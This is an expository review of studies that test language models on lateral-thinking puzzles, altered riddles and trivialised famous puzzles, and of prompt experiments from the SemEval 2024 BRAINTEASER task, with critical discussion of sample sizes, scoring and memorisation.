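Tang's BrainBench, published in March 2026, comes closer to testing defaults, because Tang sent the models each question with no instructions or examples and had them write their own answers. Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode scored highest of the eight models, with 80.3%. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored lowest, with 39.7% each.

Most of the 20 categories concern neglected facts, as in the car-wash question. One covers the kind of default assumption that stumpers rely on, for example that a surgeon is a man or that a dark scene takes place at night.

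| Category | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object must be present for the plan to work | 40.0% | GPT-4o Mini, 0% | Claude Opus 4.6, 73% |
| A key word has a different scope, such as "exactly" or "at least" | 50.0% | GPT-4o Mini, 40% | GPT-4o, 60% |
| A default assumption misleads | 51.7% | GPT-4o Mini, 7% | Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning mode, 87% |
| Growth is faster than it seems | 95.0% | GPT-4o Mini, 80% | Several models, 100% |

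Models averaged 51.7% on default assumptions, but scores ranged from 7% to 87%, so the average doesn't describe a typical model. Newer models had evidently become much better at questioning such assumptions, but they had not become much better in the category about the scope of words, where no model did better than GPT-4o, released in 2024.

These figures are rough. Each model's score in a category rests on only five questions, apparently asked three times each, so a single question that a model always gets wrong lowers that score by 20 points. The benchmark also has no human scores. Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model, and without testing people we can't tell whether those questions are especially hard or the answer key is wrong.

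Reasoning mode raised scores by about three points overall, but some categories changed much more. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gained most on questions about what a speaker really wants (27 and 33 points, respectively), and both gained 20 points on questions that contain their own answer. These gains are more believable than the rest because the two models agree. On default assumptions, Claude gained 20 points and GPT-5.4 gained nothing, while on the scope of words, GPT-5.4 gained 13 points and Claude lost 20.

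Tang interprets the losses as overthinking, in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct first idea. That does happen, but a loss of 20 points here is three answers out of 15. Scores can also change for other reasons, such as translation. When Tang translated the questions into Chinese, Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning mode gained six points, twice its gain from reasoning mode in English.

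### Insight and brute force

A model can also solve a puzzle without the insight the puzzle is meant to require. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, looked for this in 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from the website Braingle. Their collection is also called BRAINTEASER but is unrelated to the earlier one. They count a solution as creative if it reframes the problem or finds a shortcut, and as brute force if it works through the possibilities until one fits.

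One puzzle asks for a six-digit number and gives several clues. The longest clue concerns the sum of the number and five rearrangements of it. These six numbers are all the rotations of the original, so each digit appears once in every position, and the sum must be 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts with this shortcut because it rules out most candidates at once. OpenAI's o3 left the clue until last and never used the shortcut. It wrote out the six numbers for its candidate, 416723, added them up to get 2,555,553, and checked the first and last digits.

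All seven models in the study sometimes used brute force where the human solution didn't, though the stronger ones did so less often. When the prompt asked for rigorous mathematical reasoning and discouraged guesswork and brute force, the models used brute force less, but their accuracy barely changed. o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematical puzzles with or without these instructions, and its score on the logical puzzles rose from 68.4% to 71.2%. That gain of about three points deserves little weight, because the paper reports o3's score on the mathematical puzzles with the same prompt plus a hint as 88.8% in the text and 81.2% in the table. The brute-force results are also less certain because o3 judged which solutions used brute force, including its own.

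Han and colleagues found that models used brute force more often on puzzles whose human solution they couldn't summarise correctly. This suggests that they often fell back on brute force because the better idea was beyond them. Telling a model to avoid brute force doesn't supply that idea, which may explain why a change of method didn't bring more right answers. Similarly, in the cowboy riddle, a model can follow an instruction to stop counting days and still not consider that the horse might be named after a day.

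In another experiment, they took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong, presented the correct human solution as faulty, and asked models to correct it with the help of o3's answer. The models agreed that the correct solution was wrong in more than 60% of cases. The percentage is imprecise because there were only 14 puzzles, but it shows how readily models at the time accepted claims in prompts, even when the prompt included the correct solution.

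### Scores since mid-2026

The newest models do far better, though the recent tests each measure something slightly different from lateral thinking.

SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice trick questions about space, time and social situations. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% when the benchmark was new. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports an average of 83.7% for nine people without special training and a score of 81.9% for Claude Fable. In September 2026, two models passed the human average, Claude Fable 5.1 with 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%, according to *SimpleBench* (2026) by the browser company Tabbit. A lead of about three points means little when only nine people were tested, but the rise from 41.7% is large.

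These scores are less relevant to the cowboy puzzle than they appear, because the standard prompt tells the model that it is an expert who will "always pick the most realistic answer", as quoted in Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. This suits the questions, most of which hide a plain fact behind distracting details, as the car-wash question does. High scores show that models have become good at holding on to common sense despite distractions, but they don't show whether models can drop an assumption.

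Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Puzzling-Bench*, tested models on puzzles from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where hobbyists set puzzles for one another. The model writes an answer, with no options to choose from, and another model judges whether it matches the one the puzzle's author accepted. On a sample of 255 puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8%, Claude Opus 5.5 66.1% and Claude Haiku 4.5 28.3%. Haiku had scored 74.3% on BrainBench, so these puzzles are much harder.

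The paper gives no separate score for lateral thinking, and riddles are the closest category. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 84% of them and Opus 5.5 solved 67%. Of the 75 riddles that all nine models completed, only three went unsolved. One of the three is about something that is gone before you know it and yet goes on and on. The accepted answer is pi, or pie, but both leading models answered "time". That is the conventional answer, but it fits every word of the riddle, and many people would prefer it. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the puzzles have more than one valid answer, and they gave no credit for the alternatives.

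Solving the cowboy puzzle also requires thinking of a rare use for a common word, which models now do better than most people. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tests this with Dutch puzzles in which three clues lead to one word. For example, the answer "advocaat" means both "lawyer" and an egg liqueur, and is also a football coach's surname. GPT-5.6 Sol got 88.8% right, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, got 59.2%. People in the study got between 49.5% and 61.0%.

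Knowledge of Dutch Wikipedia, the source of the clues, probably accounts for part of the lead. A simple text search using the Wikipedia descriptions found 69% of the answers among about 2,000 candidates. Even so, a current model that fails to see that "Wednesday" is the horse probably didn't look for another sense of the word. The Dutch prompt told the models to look for one shared word, while the cowboy puzzle includes no such instruction.

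The worst results come from situation puzzles, in which a storyteller describes a strange outcome and players ask yes-or-no questions until they can explain it. *What to Ask Next?* (2025) calls the game "turtle soup". *Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 46 such puzzles, with 20 turns for each. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 Mini 17.4% and Qwen3 Max 4.3%. No model solved any when it had to answer immediately, but this is little evidence about the models' imagination, since the researchers had picked puzzles that can't be solved without asking questions.

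These percentages amount to 14, 8 and 2 puzzles. Several of the models were small or fast versions, and all predate mid-2026. Scores on other puzzles have risen so much since then that the best models would probably now score well above 30%.

### What a right answer leaves open

Published puzzles may be in a model's training data. The BRAINTEASER puzzles were on public websites before 2023 and a research contest reused them in 2024, so a current model that scored 95% on them might be recalling the answers. Models do fail on altered riddles whose originals they know. Comparing scores on older and newer puzzles partly tests for memorisation. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 76.7% of the Puzzling Stack Exchange puzzles from 2020 or earlier, and 66.7% of those that appeared after its training data ended. Sharma and colleagues point out that the newer puzzles might be harder. There were only 56 of them, so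 the ten-point gap could also be chance. If memorisation does explain the gap, it accounts for a fairly small part of the score.

Multiple choice affects the results more than one might guess. Jiang and colleagues gave people and ChatGPT 30 of the puzzles in new settings without any options, and three experts marked the answers from 0 to 5. People averaged 2.64 and ChatGPT 2.62. Both averages fell below 3, the mark for a wrong answer that used a similar idea to the right one. With options, people had been about 30 points ahead on sentence puzzles. Much of that lead must have come from recognising a good explanation on sight, or from ruling out bad ones, as when someone rejects a half-mile jump without having thought of ice.

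An answer also doesn't show how a model read the question. In one BRAINTEASER puzzle, the models had to pick the animal that has no wings but will fly, and they chose an eagle over a caterpillar. They may have taken "will fly" to mean "can fly", the default reading, or overlooked "no wings" and associated flying with birds. The first mistake calls for an instruction to look for another meaning, and the second for one to read carefully. ChatGPT's prompt was to give only the choice, so there is no explanation to examine.

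Situation puzzles are better in this respect because a player's questions show which assumptions it has thought to check. A player who asks whether Wednesday is a day of the week has already found the assumption that blocks the solution. But the replies also help, and after enough of them a player may reach the solution by elimination. Yue and colleagues report how many puzzles each model solved and how many turns it took, but these figures don't distinguish models that thought to question the assumption from models that reached the solution by elimination.

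BRAINTEASER and BrainBench also lack plain twins for their trick questions, so a model loses nothing on either test through over-application.

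## Altered riddles: when the familiar trick answer becomes the default

A model that looked for a trick in every question could do well on BRAINTEASER, but it would do badly on altered riddles, which have plain answers despite resembling famous riddles. In June 2026 Fascendini and colleagues published a test of nine models, which got 84.9% of genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of altered ones, mostly because they gave trick answers to questions that didn't need them. A hundred people showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of genuine riddles and 80.5% of altered ones right.

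### A worked pair and two ways of scoring

The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, keeping the phrasing and length about the same. In one original riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket. The solution is that the last person takes the basket with the egg in it, whereas most readers assume that everyone who takes an egg takes it out of the basket. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is left without any trick.

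The trick answer doesn't work in the altered version. If the last of the five people took the basket with their egg still inside, the other four would have removed one egg each, and the basket would hold two. Subtraction shows this, so a model that still gives the trick answer probably didn't check the numbers.

The cowboy pair is less clear-cut. In the wording shown to the models and people, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so a horse named Sunday is unnecessary but contradicts nothing. The researchers used both strict scoring, which accepts only the standard answer, and permissive scoring, which also accepts other answers that make sense. Permissive scoring therefore counts the horse as right in both versions, and it accepts a plain answer to the genuine riddle, that the cowboy arrived at midnight and left the same morning.

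The percentages above come from permissive scoring, which raised people's scores a lot on genuine riddles but only from 77.4% to 80.5% on altered ones. The models' drop from genuine to altered riddles was somewhat larger under strict scoring, so permissive scoring doesn't explain the drop. But permissive scoring can hide over-application, since a model gets credit for an answer that brings in a horse when the question doesn't require one. The researchers therefore also recorded whether each answer used a trick or took the question at face value. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the models' answers this way and mostly agreed with a person who checked 240 of them.

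### Opposite mistakes

Each model answered all 60 questions ten times, with every question in a separate request. The prompt called them word problems, not riddles.

| | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Used a trick on genuine riddles | Used a trick on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% |

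Models did respond to the content of the questions, but they were less selective than people about when to use a trick. As the last two columns show, people used a trick 52 points more often on genuine riddles than on altered ones, while models used one only 33 points more often. A single overall score would hide this difference almost completely, because models averaged 67.9% across both kinds of riddle and people averaged 65.8%.

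About 45% of the models' answers to altered riddles were wrong and relied on an invented trick. Such answers made up 90.8% of the models' errors on these riddles, but that share is less striking than it sounds, because taking an altered riddle literally nearly always gives the right answer, which leaves few other ways to go wrong. People's errors on genuine riddles were more mixed. In 57.6% of them, the person had taken the question literally, and in the rest, the person had tried an unusual reading that didn't work.

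The models and the people worked under different conditions. People had no time limit, while the models had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers also excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, but didn't do the same for the models, which had probably seen many of the genuine riddles in training. The models' lead on genuine riddles is therefore weak evidence that they have more insight than people.

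People's lead over the models on altered riddles is harder to explain away, although they had good reason to expect tricks, since each person got three genuine and three altered riddles in random order. The models saw one question at a time, with no other riddles to suggest a trick.

### What memory explains

To measure how well each model had memorized the genuine riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave it the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. In a pilot, 20% was often too little to identify the riddle, while 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?" A model that reproduces the rest almost exactly has very probably seen the riddle before. All nine models could do this for a well-known riddle whose answer is an echo.

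The researchers then compared recall with accuracy, using odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), its odds of solving that riddle were multiplied by 1.43, and its odds of solving the altered twin were multiplied by 0.76. A model that would otherwise have an even chance on both would solve the genuine riddle about 59% of the time and the altered one about 43% of the time.

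This is a moderate effect. By the same arithmetic, even reducing recall by two standard deviations would raise a score of 50% on altered riddles only to about 63%, well below models' scores on genuine ones. The results for individual models also suggest that memory of the exact wording is only part of the cause.

| Model | Genuine riddles recalled almost word for word | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right |
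|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

Qwen3.5 could recite only one of the 30 riddles, yet it got about half of the altered versions wrong. It may have memorized more riddles than it can recite, since it closely paraphrased many of them. But its score is also consistent with models learning a general habit of giving trick answers to riddles, in addition to memorizing particular answers.

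Gemini 3.1 Pro used a trick on only about 3% of the altered riddles, while every other model did so on more than a third. Excluding Gemini, the average score on altered riddles is 46%. Gemini recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, so a model can recall the original answer without giving it for the altered version.

It isn't clear what made the difference. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used reasoning mode, but they switched it off only for Qwen3.5 and left the others at their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons by default, that could have helped it detect the changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran at its default settings and scored 47.0%, so those settings probably don't fully explain the difference.

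### Famous puzzles made easy

Hobbyists had noticed the same failure earlier. The GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) collected about 50 altered puzzles and riddles in *Misguided Attention*. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling a lever would send it towards a living person. In another, the task is to measure 60 minutes with two ropes that each take 60 minutes to burn, so burning one is enough. Some puzzles become impossible when altered, such as measuring four litres with a six-litre and a 12-litre jug, and a model should reject these instead of looking for a clever solution.

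The collection is better for finding failures than for measuring them, because for some riddles it gives a wrong answer but not the correct one. For example, the note under a riddle that begins "I never shave, but my beard stays the same" says only that the answer is definitely not a barber. cpldcpu remarked that models had steadily improved, especially once OpenAI's o1 began to reason before replying.

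In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) report measurements that support this. They took 97 well-known logic puzzles and made each one trivial with the smallest change they could. In one puzzle, there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and turn maroon.

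| Model | Reasons at length before replying | Famous puzzles right | Trivial versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 77.3% | 48.5% |
| o1 | Yes | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 87.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | Yes | 87.6% | 74.2% |

Human annotators marked these answers and looked for material that a model had wrongly carried over from the famous version. For 22 of the 97 trivial puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer that followed the original solution almost exactly. On the easy chameleon puzzle, it correctly answered yes, but its reasoning was flawed. It adapted the original proof and found that nothing ruled out a single colour, without noticing that the chameleons could simply pair off. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), models also mostly kept the reasoning from the original puzzles when solving the trivial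 ones.

Malek and colleagues checked whether the models failed because of the familiar wording. For 64 of the trivial puzzles, they had models write a version with the same logic in a new setting, and edited the results where necessary. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models in this comparison did better on the new versions, by five points (o3) to 19 points (GPT-4o), so part of the difficulty comes from resemblance to the familiar puzzles. But scores on the new versions ranged from only 48% to 80%, so either the puzzles were less trivial than the researchers thought or the models had other problems with them.

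### Whether more reasoning helps

The reasoning models in the table above did better on the trivial puzzles, but most were also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied how long the same model reasoned about trivial questions they wrote to sound like famous paradoxes. One question, based on the birthday paradox, mentions a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one).

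Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate on these questions as they reasoned for longer. They often began their written reasoning by identifying the resemblance to a paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's solution. Adding irrelevant mathematical puzzles to the prompt tended to improve accuracy when the researchers set the amount of reasoning, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, which is consistent with the improvement on the reworded puzzles.

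A reasoning model can change a question to fit a familiar answer. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), one model treated "permanently infertile" rabbits as temporarily infertile, which let it use the solution to a famous puzzle about breeding rabbits.

Reasoning can help a model detect that a familiar solution doesn't fit, but it also gives the model more time to apply that solution. None of these studies included GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, the leading models on the Puzzling Stack Exchange riddles. They would probably do much better than most of the models tested, given that o3 scored 74.2% on trivial puzzles and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on altered riddles. How much better is unmeasured, and a high score on genuine riddles is a poor guide to performance on altered ones, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 show.

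### Familiar cases in medicine

The same failure can occur in questions that aren't riddles. In July 2025, Shelly Soffer and three colleagues published a study in *npj Digital Medicine* that combined altered lateral-thinking puzzles with altered medical-ethics cases. They ran each question ten times on seven models, according to Mind Matters News' *Chatbots Flunk at Resolving Medical Ethics Dilemmas* (2025). The models included o1, which has "subtle blind spots" according to the study, as quoted in MLO's *Potential medical ethics errors in AI* (2025).

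One of the puzzles adapts a riddle about a boy who needs surgery after a car accident that, in the usual version, kills his father. The surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son", and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Soffer and colleagues changed the riddle to say explicitly that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where part of the team worked. The original riddle catches people who assume that surgeons are men, so a model that answers "his mother" may seem free of that assumption when it has only learned the riddle.

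In the usual version of one medical case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the question is whether doctors should override them. The researchers changed the case so that the parents had already agreed. Many models still recommended overriding the parents, as if they had refused. A doctor who followed that advice could waste time preparing for a dispute with parents who had agreed to the treatment.

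Mount Sinai reports only that "some" or "many" models failed, so the size of the effect can't be compared with that for riddles. The results do show that the problem extends beyond wordplay, since the usual answer to the transfusion case is just the one that normally goes with the story and involves no lateral thinking.

### Habits from earlier problems

People also stick with familiar solutions, a tendency psychologists call a mental set, or the Einstellung effect. In a classic experiment with water jugs, people who had learned a complicated method for measuring out water kept using it when a simpler one would have worked.

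In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) used 12 sums to test GPT-4o and two Llama models for this effect. Six of the sums have a shortcut. In 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, for example, the sevens cancel, leaving 5 + 9. The other six, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, require the full calculation. If a mental set formed, models that saw the sums without shortcuts first should have missed the shortcuts or taken more steps.

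That didn't happen. Seeing the other kind of sum first raised accuracy in eight of 12 comparisons, lowered it in only one, and made no difference to the number of steps in correct answers. The models did take three steps instead of one when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, which Haq and colleagues interpret as evidence of a mental set. But a model that has to write out its reasoning will take more steps whether or not it has a mental set.

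The scoring also seems to be flawed. Three of the 12 answers in the published key are wrong. For example, the missing number in 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 is 16, but the key gives 15. With that key, a model that solved every sum correctly would score four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the long ones. Those are the highest scores in the study, and GPT-4o got them every time it wrote out its reasoning, so it may have made no mistakes in those runs. The study is therefore very weak evidence for or against mental sets in models.

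Altered riddles also test a habit that was formed before the test began. In the water-jug experiment, people learned the method during the session. A model that brings up the cowboy's horse learned that answer in training, so it can give it without having seen another riddle in the prompt.

### When it is reasonable to expect a trick

Fascendini and colleagues argue that models fail to check whether a question calls for a trick, even though expecting one may seem rational because nearly every riddle has one. The results for people support this. Half of the riddles people saw had a trick, yet they used one on only 11.6% of the altered riddles, so expecting a trick evidently doesn't prevent a careful reader from noticing that there isn't one.

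The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. One altered riddle asks what you call a fly with wings. Hardly anyone would ask this sincerely, so a reader might fairly suspect a joke. Another asks which of three doors is safest. The first leads to an empty room, the second to an assassin, and the third to a lion that hasn't eaten for three days. In the original riddle the lion hasn't eaten for three years, so it must be dead and its door is the safest. A model that still picks the lion after three days is wrong, and the speaker's possible intentions don't excuse the mistake.

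These results narrow the claim that models default to common sense. People found altered riddles easier than genuine ones, but all nine models did worse on them. A model's default reading seems to depend on what a question resembles. A question about a short trip resembles others where walking is the sensible choice. A question about a cowboy and a horse resembles a riddle, so models often default to the unconventional reading.

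An instruction to look for an unusual meaning could therefore make models less accurate on questions that resemble riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 got 97.7% of the genuine riddles right without one, so it had almost no room to improve there. It already gave trick answers to most of the altered riddles, where it would have done better to check first whether the plain reading worked.

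## Telling a model to think unconventionally: prompt experiments on lateral-thinking puzzles

Telling a model to think unconventionally had small and inconsistent effects on its lateral-thinking puzzle scores in the few experiments that tried it. Most of these experiments date from early 2024, when research teams added such instructions to their prompts for a contest built on BRAINTEASER. In the 11 most comparable results from that contest, five scores rose, five fell and one stayed the same. Only two changed by more than five points, and both gains probably had other causes. Nobody seems to have tested this carefully on current models, which may respond differently.

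### What a clean test needs

In the basic design, a researcher gives a model the same puzzles with and without an added instruction and changes nothing else. If the researcher also adds worked examples or asks for a chain of thought, nobody can tell which change made the difference. Taking the baseline score from someone else's experiment also spoils the comparison.

Researchers also have to run each prompt more than once, because the same model can answer an identical prompt differently each time. A technical report from the Wharton business school found this, and found that average scores often hide it. Sharma and colleagues ran two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, twice on 215 puzzles with identical prompts. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but between nine and 13 answers changed from right to wrong, and between nine and 13 from wrong to right. *Darmok* (2026),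 a study of cryptic crosswords, included the same check in its prompt experiment. Running the same prompt twice on 463 clues changed one model's score by two clues and another's by up to seven.

So about one puzzle in ten can change from right to wrong, or back, by chance. If an instruction changes results at a similar rate, a researcher needs roughly 300 puzzles, by a standard calculation, to have a good chance of detecting a real gain of five percentage points. Most of the experiments below used far fewer.

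Adding any sentence to a prompt may change some answers, whatever the sentence means, so a third prompt with a neutral sentence of similar length would show how much of the effect comes from the instruction's content. The test should also include ordinary versions of the trick questions, where the commonsense reading is correct, to check whether the instruction makes the model reject that reading when it shouldn't.

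### What BRAINTEASER told the models

Jiang and colleagues didn't design BRAINTEASER to test instructions, and their results can't show whether instructions work. They report telling ChatGPT that the puzzles needed creative thinking, but the prompt in their appendix only asks it to "pick the best choice for the brain teaser", so the label "brain teaser" may have been the only hint ChatGPT received.

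The other models' prompts didn't include even that. FlanT5's prompt, taken from a set of science questions, just asked for the correct answer, and T0's asked for "the most suitable option". The human participants got the most encouragement, since their instructions ended with "Try to Think out of Box". So the gaps between ChatGPT, the other models and people are partly due to differences in their instructions.

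The main results don't include a run in which ChatGPT saw the puzzles without the label, so the label's effect is unknown. Judging by the contest results, it was probably small. ChatGPT led the largest FlanT5 model by almost 29 points on sentence puzzles, and a label is unlikely to explain much of that lead.

### The 2024 contest

SemEval is a yearly contest in which research teams work on the same language tasks. One of the 2024 tasks used the BRAINTEASER puzzles (Jiang, Ilievski and Ma (2024), in *SemEval-2024 Task 9*). The organisers released about 80% of the puzzles with answers, for training, and kept the rest for the final test. The test had 120 sentence puzzles (40 originals with two variants each) and 96 word puzzles. The final ranking included 48 teams for sentence puzzles and 37 for word puzzles.

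Most teams changed several things at once to get high scores. The organisers also warn against comparing contest scores with those in the original BRAINTEASER paper. With so many systems and so few test puzzles, some systems were likely to do well by luck. Many of the tricks in the test probably also appeared in the training puzzles.

Sadeghi, Abaskohi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) tested instructions most directly, in *uTeBC-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 9*. They wrote three descriptions of the task. The simplest only defines a riddle as something phrased "so as to require ingenuity". A short description adds that riddles "may try to trick you with default assumptions" and that another perspective may help. A long one lists eleven kinds of trick, including double meanings, exaggeration and gender stereotypes about jobs.

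GPT-3.5 scored 72.5% with the plain definition, 72.5% with the short description and 75% with the long one. These scores appear to cover only the 40 original puzzles, so the long description's gain would be one puzzle. Sadeghi and colleagues also tried the descriptions with three kinds of step-by-step reasoning. The long description raised the score by one puzzle with one kind and by two with another, and lowered it by two with the third.

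Sadeghi and colleagues conclude from this that hints about the task consistently helped, but their figures don't show that. They also conclude that models do better with short, informative prompts, but GPT-3.5 did no better overall with the short description than with the bare definition. The best evidence for this second conclusion comes from Zephyr, a much smaller model, which scored 37.5% with the short description and 15% with the long one when it reasoned step by step. When it answered directly, though, it did slightly better with the long description than with the bare definition.

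Even the bare definition identifies the task as a riddle, so every condition in this experiment includes some instruction. The team tested GPT-4 only with the fuller descriptions. It scored 95% with the long description when it answered directly, which left almost no room for a better prompt to help.

### The same definition, opposite results

Gupta, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *iREL at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, came closer to a clean comparison. They first asked Gemini 1.0 Pro only to choose the right option, then repeated the test with a prompt that defined the type of puzzle. The second prompt described a sentence puzzle as one where "the puzzle-defying commonsense is centered on sentence snippets", and reminded the model to pay attention to details. This definition is barely intelligible, but it does mention defying common sense.

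Gemini's score rose from 69.2% to 73.3%, or from 83 of the 120 puzzles to 88. All five extra puzzles were variants in new settings, while the scores on the originals and the reworded versions didn't change. Gupta and colleagues had set the model to pick its most likely next word every time, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gain. But the gain was only five puzzles, so a different set of puzzles could have shown none.

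Saravanan and Wilson (2024) came close to repeating this experiment in *OUNLP at SemEval-2024 Task 9*. They gave Gemini Pro an almost identically worded definition and used the 507 sentence puzzles from the training set. This time the score fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, a loss of about 25 puzzles. Differences in the rest of their prompt may explain the drop. If so, incidental wording matters at least as much as telling the model that a puzzle defies common sense.

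GPT-3.5 improved from 28.8% to 47.7% in Saravanan and Wilson's experiment, probably because the task description repaired a faulty prompt, so the gain is weak evidence about unconventional thinking. The starting score was close to guessing, whereas ChatGPT had scored 62.7% in the original BRAINTEASER study, on a set that includes these puzzles. Saravanan and Wilson also mention elsewhere that a "bad prompt" gave GPT-3.5 exactly 28.8%. GPT-4's score hardly changed between the same two prompts.

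The other large gain was on word puzzles, where Gupta and colleagues' definition raised Gemini's score from 56.2% to 74.0%. This definition is more useful because it includes the statement that the answer "focuses on the letter composition" of the question, which is true of nearly every word puzzle in the set. That makes it close to a hint about where to find the answer, as well as an instruction on how to think. It wouldn't help with the cowboy puzzle, which doesn't depend on spelling.

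| Source | Model | Puzzles | What the instruction added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 40 sentence | Short warning about default assumptions | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 40 sentence | List of eleven tricks | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Zephyr | 40 sentence | List of eleven tricks | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 120 sentence | Definition of the puzzle type | 69.2% | 73.3% |
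| Gupta and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 96 word | Definition that mentions letters | 56.2% | 74.0% |
| Saravanan and Wilson | GPT-3.5 | 507 sentence | Task description | 28.8% | 47.7% |
| Saravanan and Wilson | GPT-4 | 507 sentence | Task description | 64.9% | 64.5% |
| Saravanan and Wilson | Gemini Pro | 507 sentence | Task description | 80.3% | 75.3% |
| Saravanan and Wilson | GPT-3.5 | 396 word | Task description | 34.6% | 34.1% |
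| Saravanan and Wilson | GPT-4 | 396 word | Task description | 50.8% | 48.7% |
| Saravanan and Wilson | Gemini Pro | 396 word | Task description | 53.1% | 49.4% |

None of these comparisons combined the instruction with worked examples or a request for a chain of thought. The instructions were also fairly mild, and most described the puzzles without telling the model how to approach them.

### Forbidding an answer and forbidding common sense

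Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) got a much bigger effect with a blunter instruction. In *HW-TSC at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, they report that GPT-3.5 solved only 17% of a sample of 100 word puzzles, which is worse than guessing, and kept choosing "None of the above". When they added a request not to choose that option because "in most cases, it is not the correct answer", the score rose to 66%.

This test-taking tip works partly by removing one of the four options. But guessing among the other three would score only about 33%, so GPT-3.5 could evidently recognise many of the right answers once the prompt discouraged it from rejecting them all. This fits the earlier suggestion about reasoning models, that a model may consider the right answer and dismiss it as far-fetched. If that is a common cause of failure, "one of these odd answers is right" may be a better instruction than "think creatively".

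The tip is hard to use outside a multiple-choice test, because someone with a real problem doesn't usually know that one of the available explanations is correct. Even in BRAINTEASER, a model that followed the tip strictly would fail every question whose correct answer is "None of the above".

The team's later prompt scored 98% on the sample, but that result is even weaker evidence about the effect of instructions. By then Li and colleagues had switched to GPT-4, added more than 20 worked examples from the training puzzles and taken a vote over five runs.

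Only one of these teams explicitly told a model to ignore common sense. Mathur, Jindal and Shrivastava (2024), in *DaVinci at SemEval-2024 Task 9*, told GPT-3.5, "You must not use commonsense", and asked it to look at the meaning from a different perspective. But the same prompt contained two worked examples with explanations, and the team never tested GPT-3.5 without the examples. They compared its results with ChatGPT's scores from the original BRAINTEASER paper, which cover the whole set of puzzles, not just the contest's test questions.

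Compared with that borrowed baseline, the score on sentence puzzles fell from 62.6% to 51.7%, while the score on word puzzles rose from 53.5% to 68.6%. With five examples instead of two, the scores were 60.8% and 84.4%. Mathur and colleagues attribute the drop on sentence puzzles to the examples, suggesting that these puzzles differ too much from one another for two examples to help. This is plausible, but the instruction could also be a cause, since in the original BRAINTEASER experiment, two examples without such an instruction left ChatGPT's score on sentence puzzles roughly unchanged.

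Sadeghi and colleagues' results offer a slightly better comparison, because they used the same 40 original test puzzles. GPT-3.5 solved 29 of them when their prompt gave only the definition of a riddle. With Mathur and colleagues' prompts, which forbade common sense, it solved 23 when given two examples and 25 when given five. Forbidding common sense may therefore have made GPT-3.5 worse at puzzles that supposedly require setting it aside, but the evidence is weak because the prompts differed in several ways and the versions of GPT-3.5 may have differed too.

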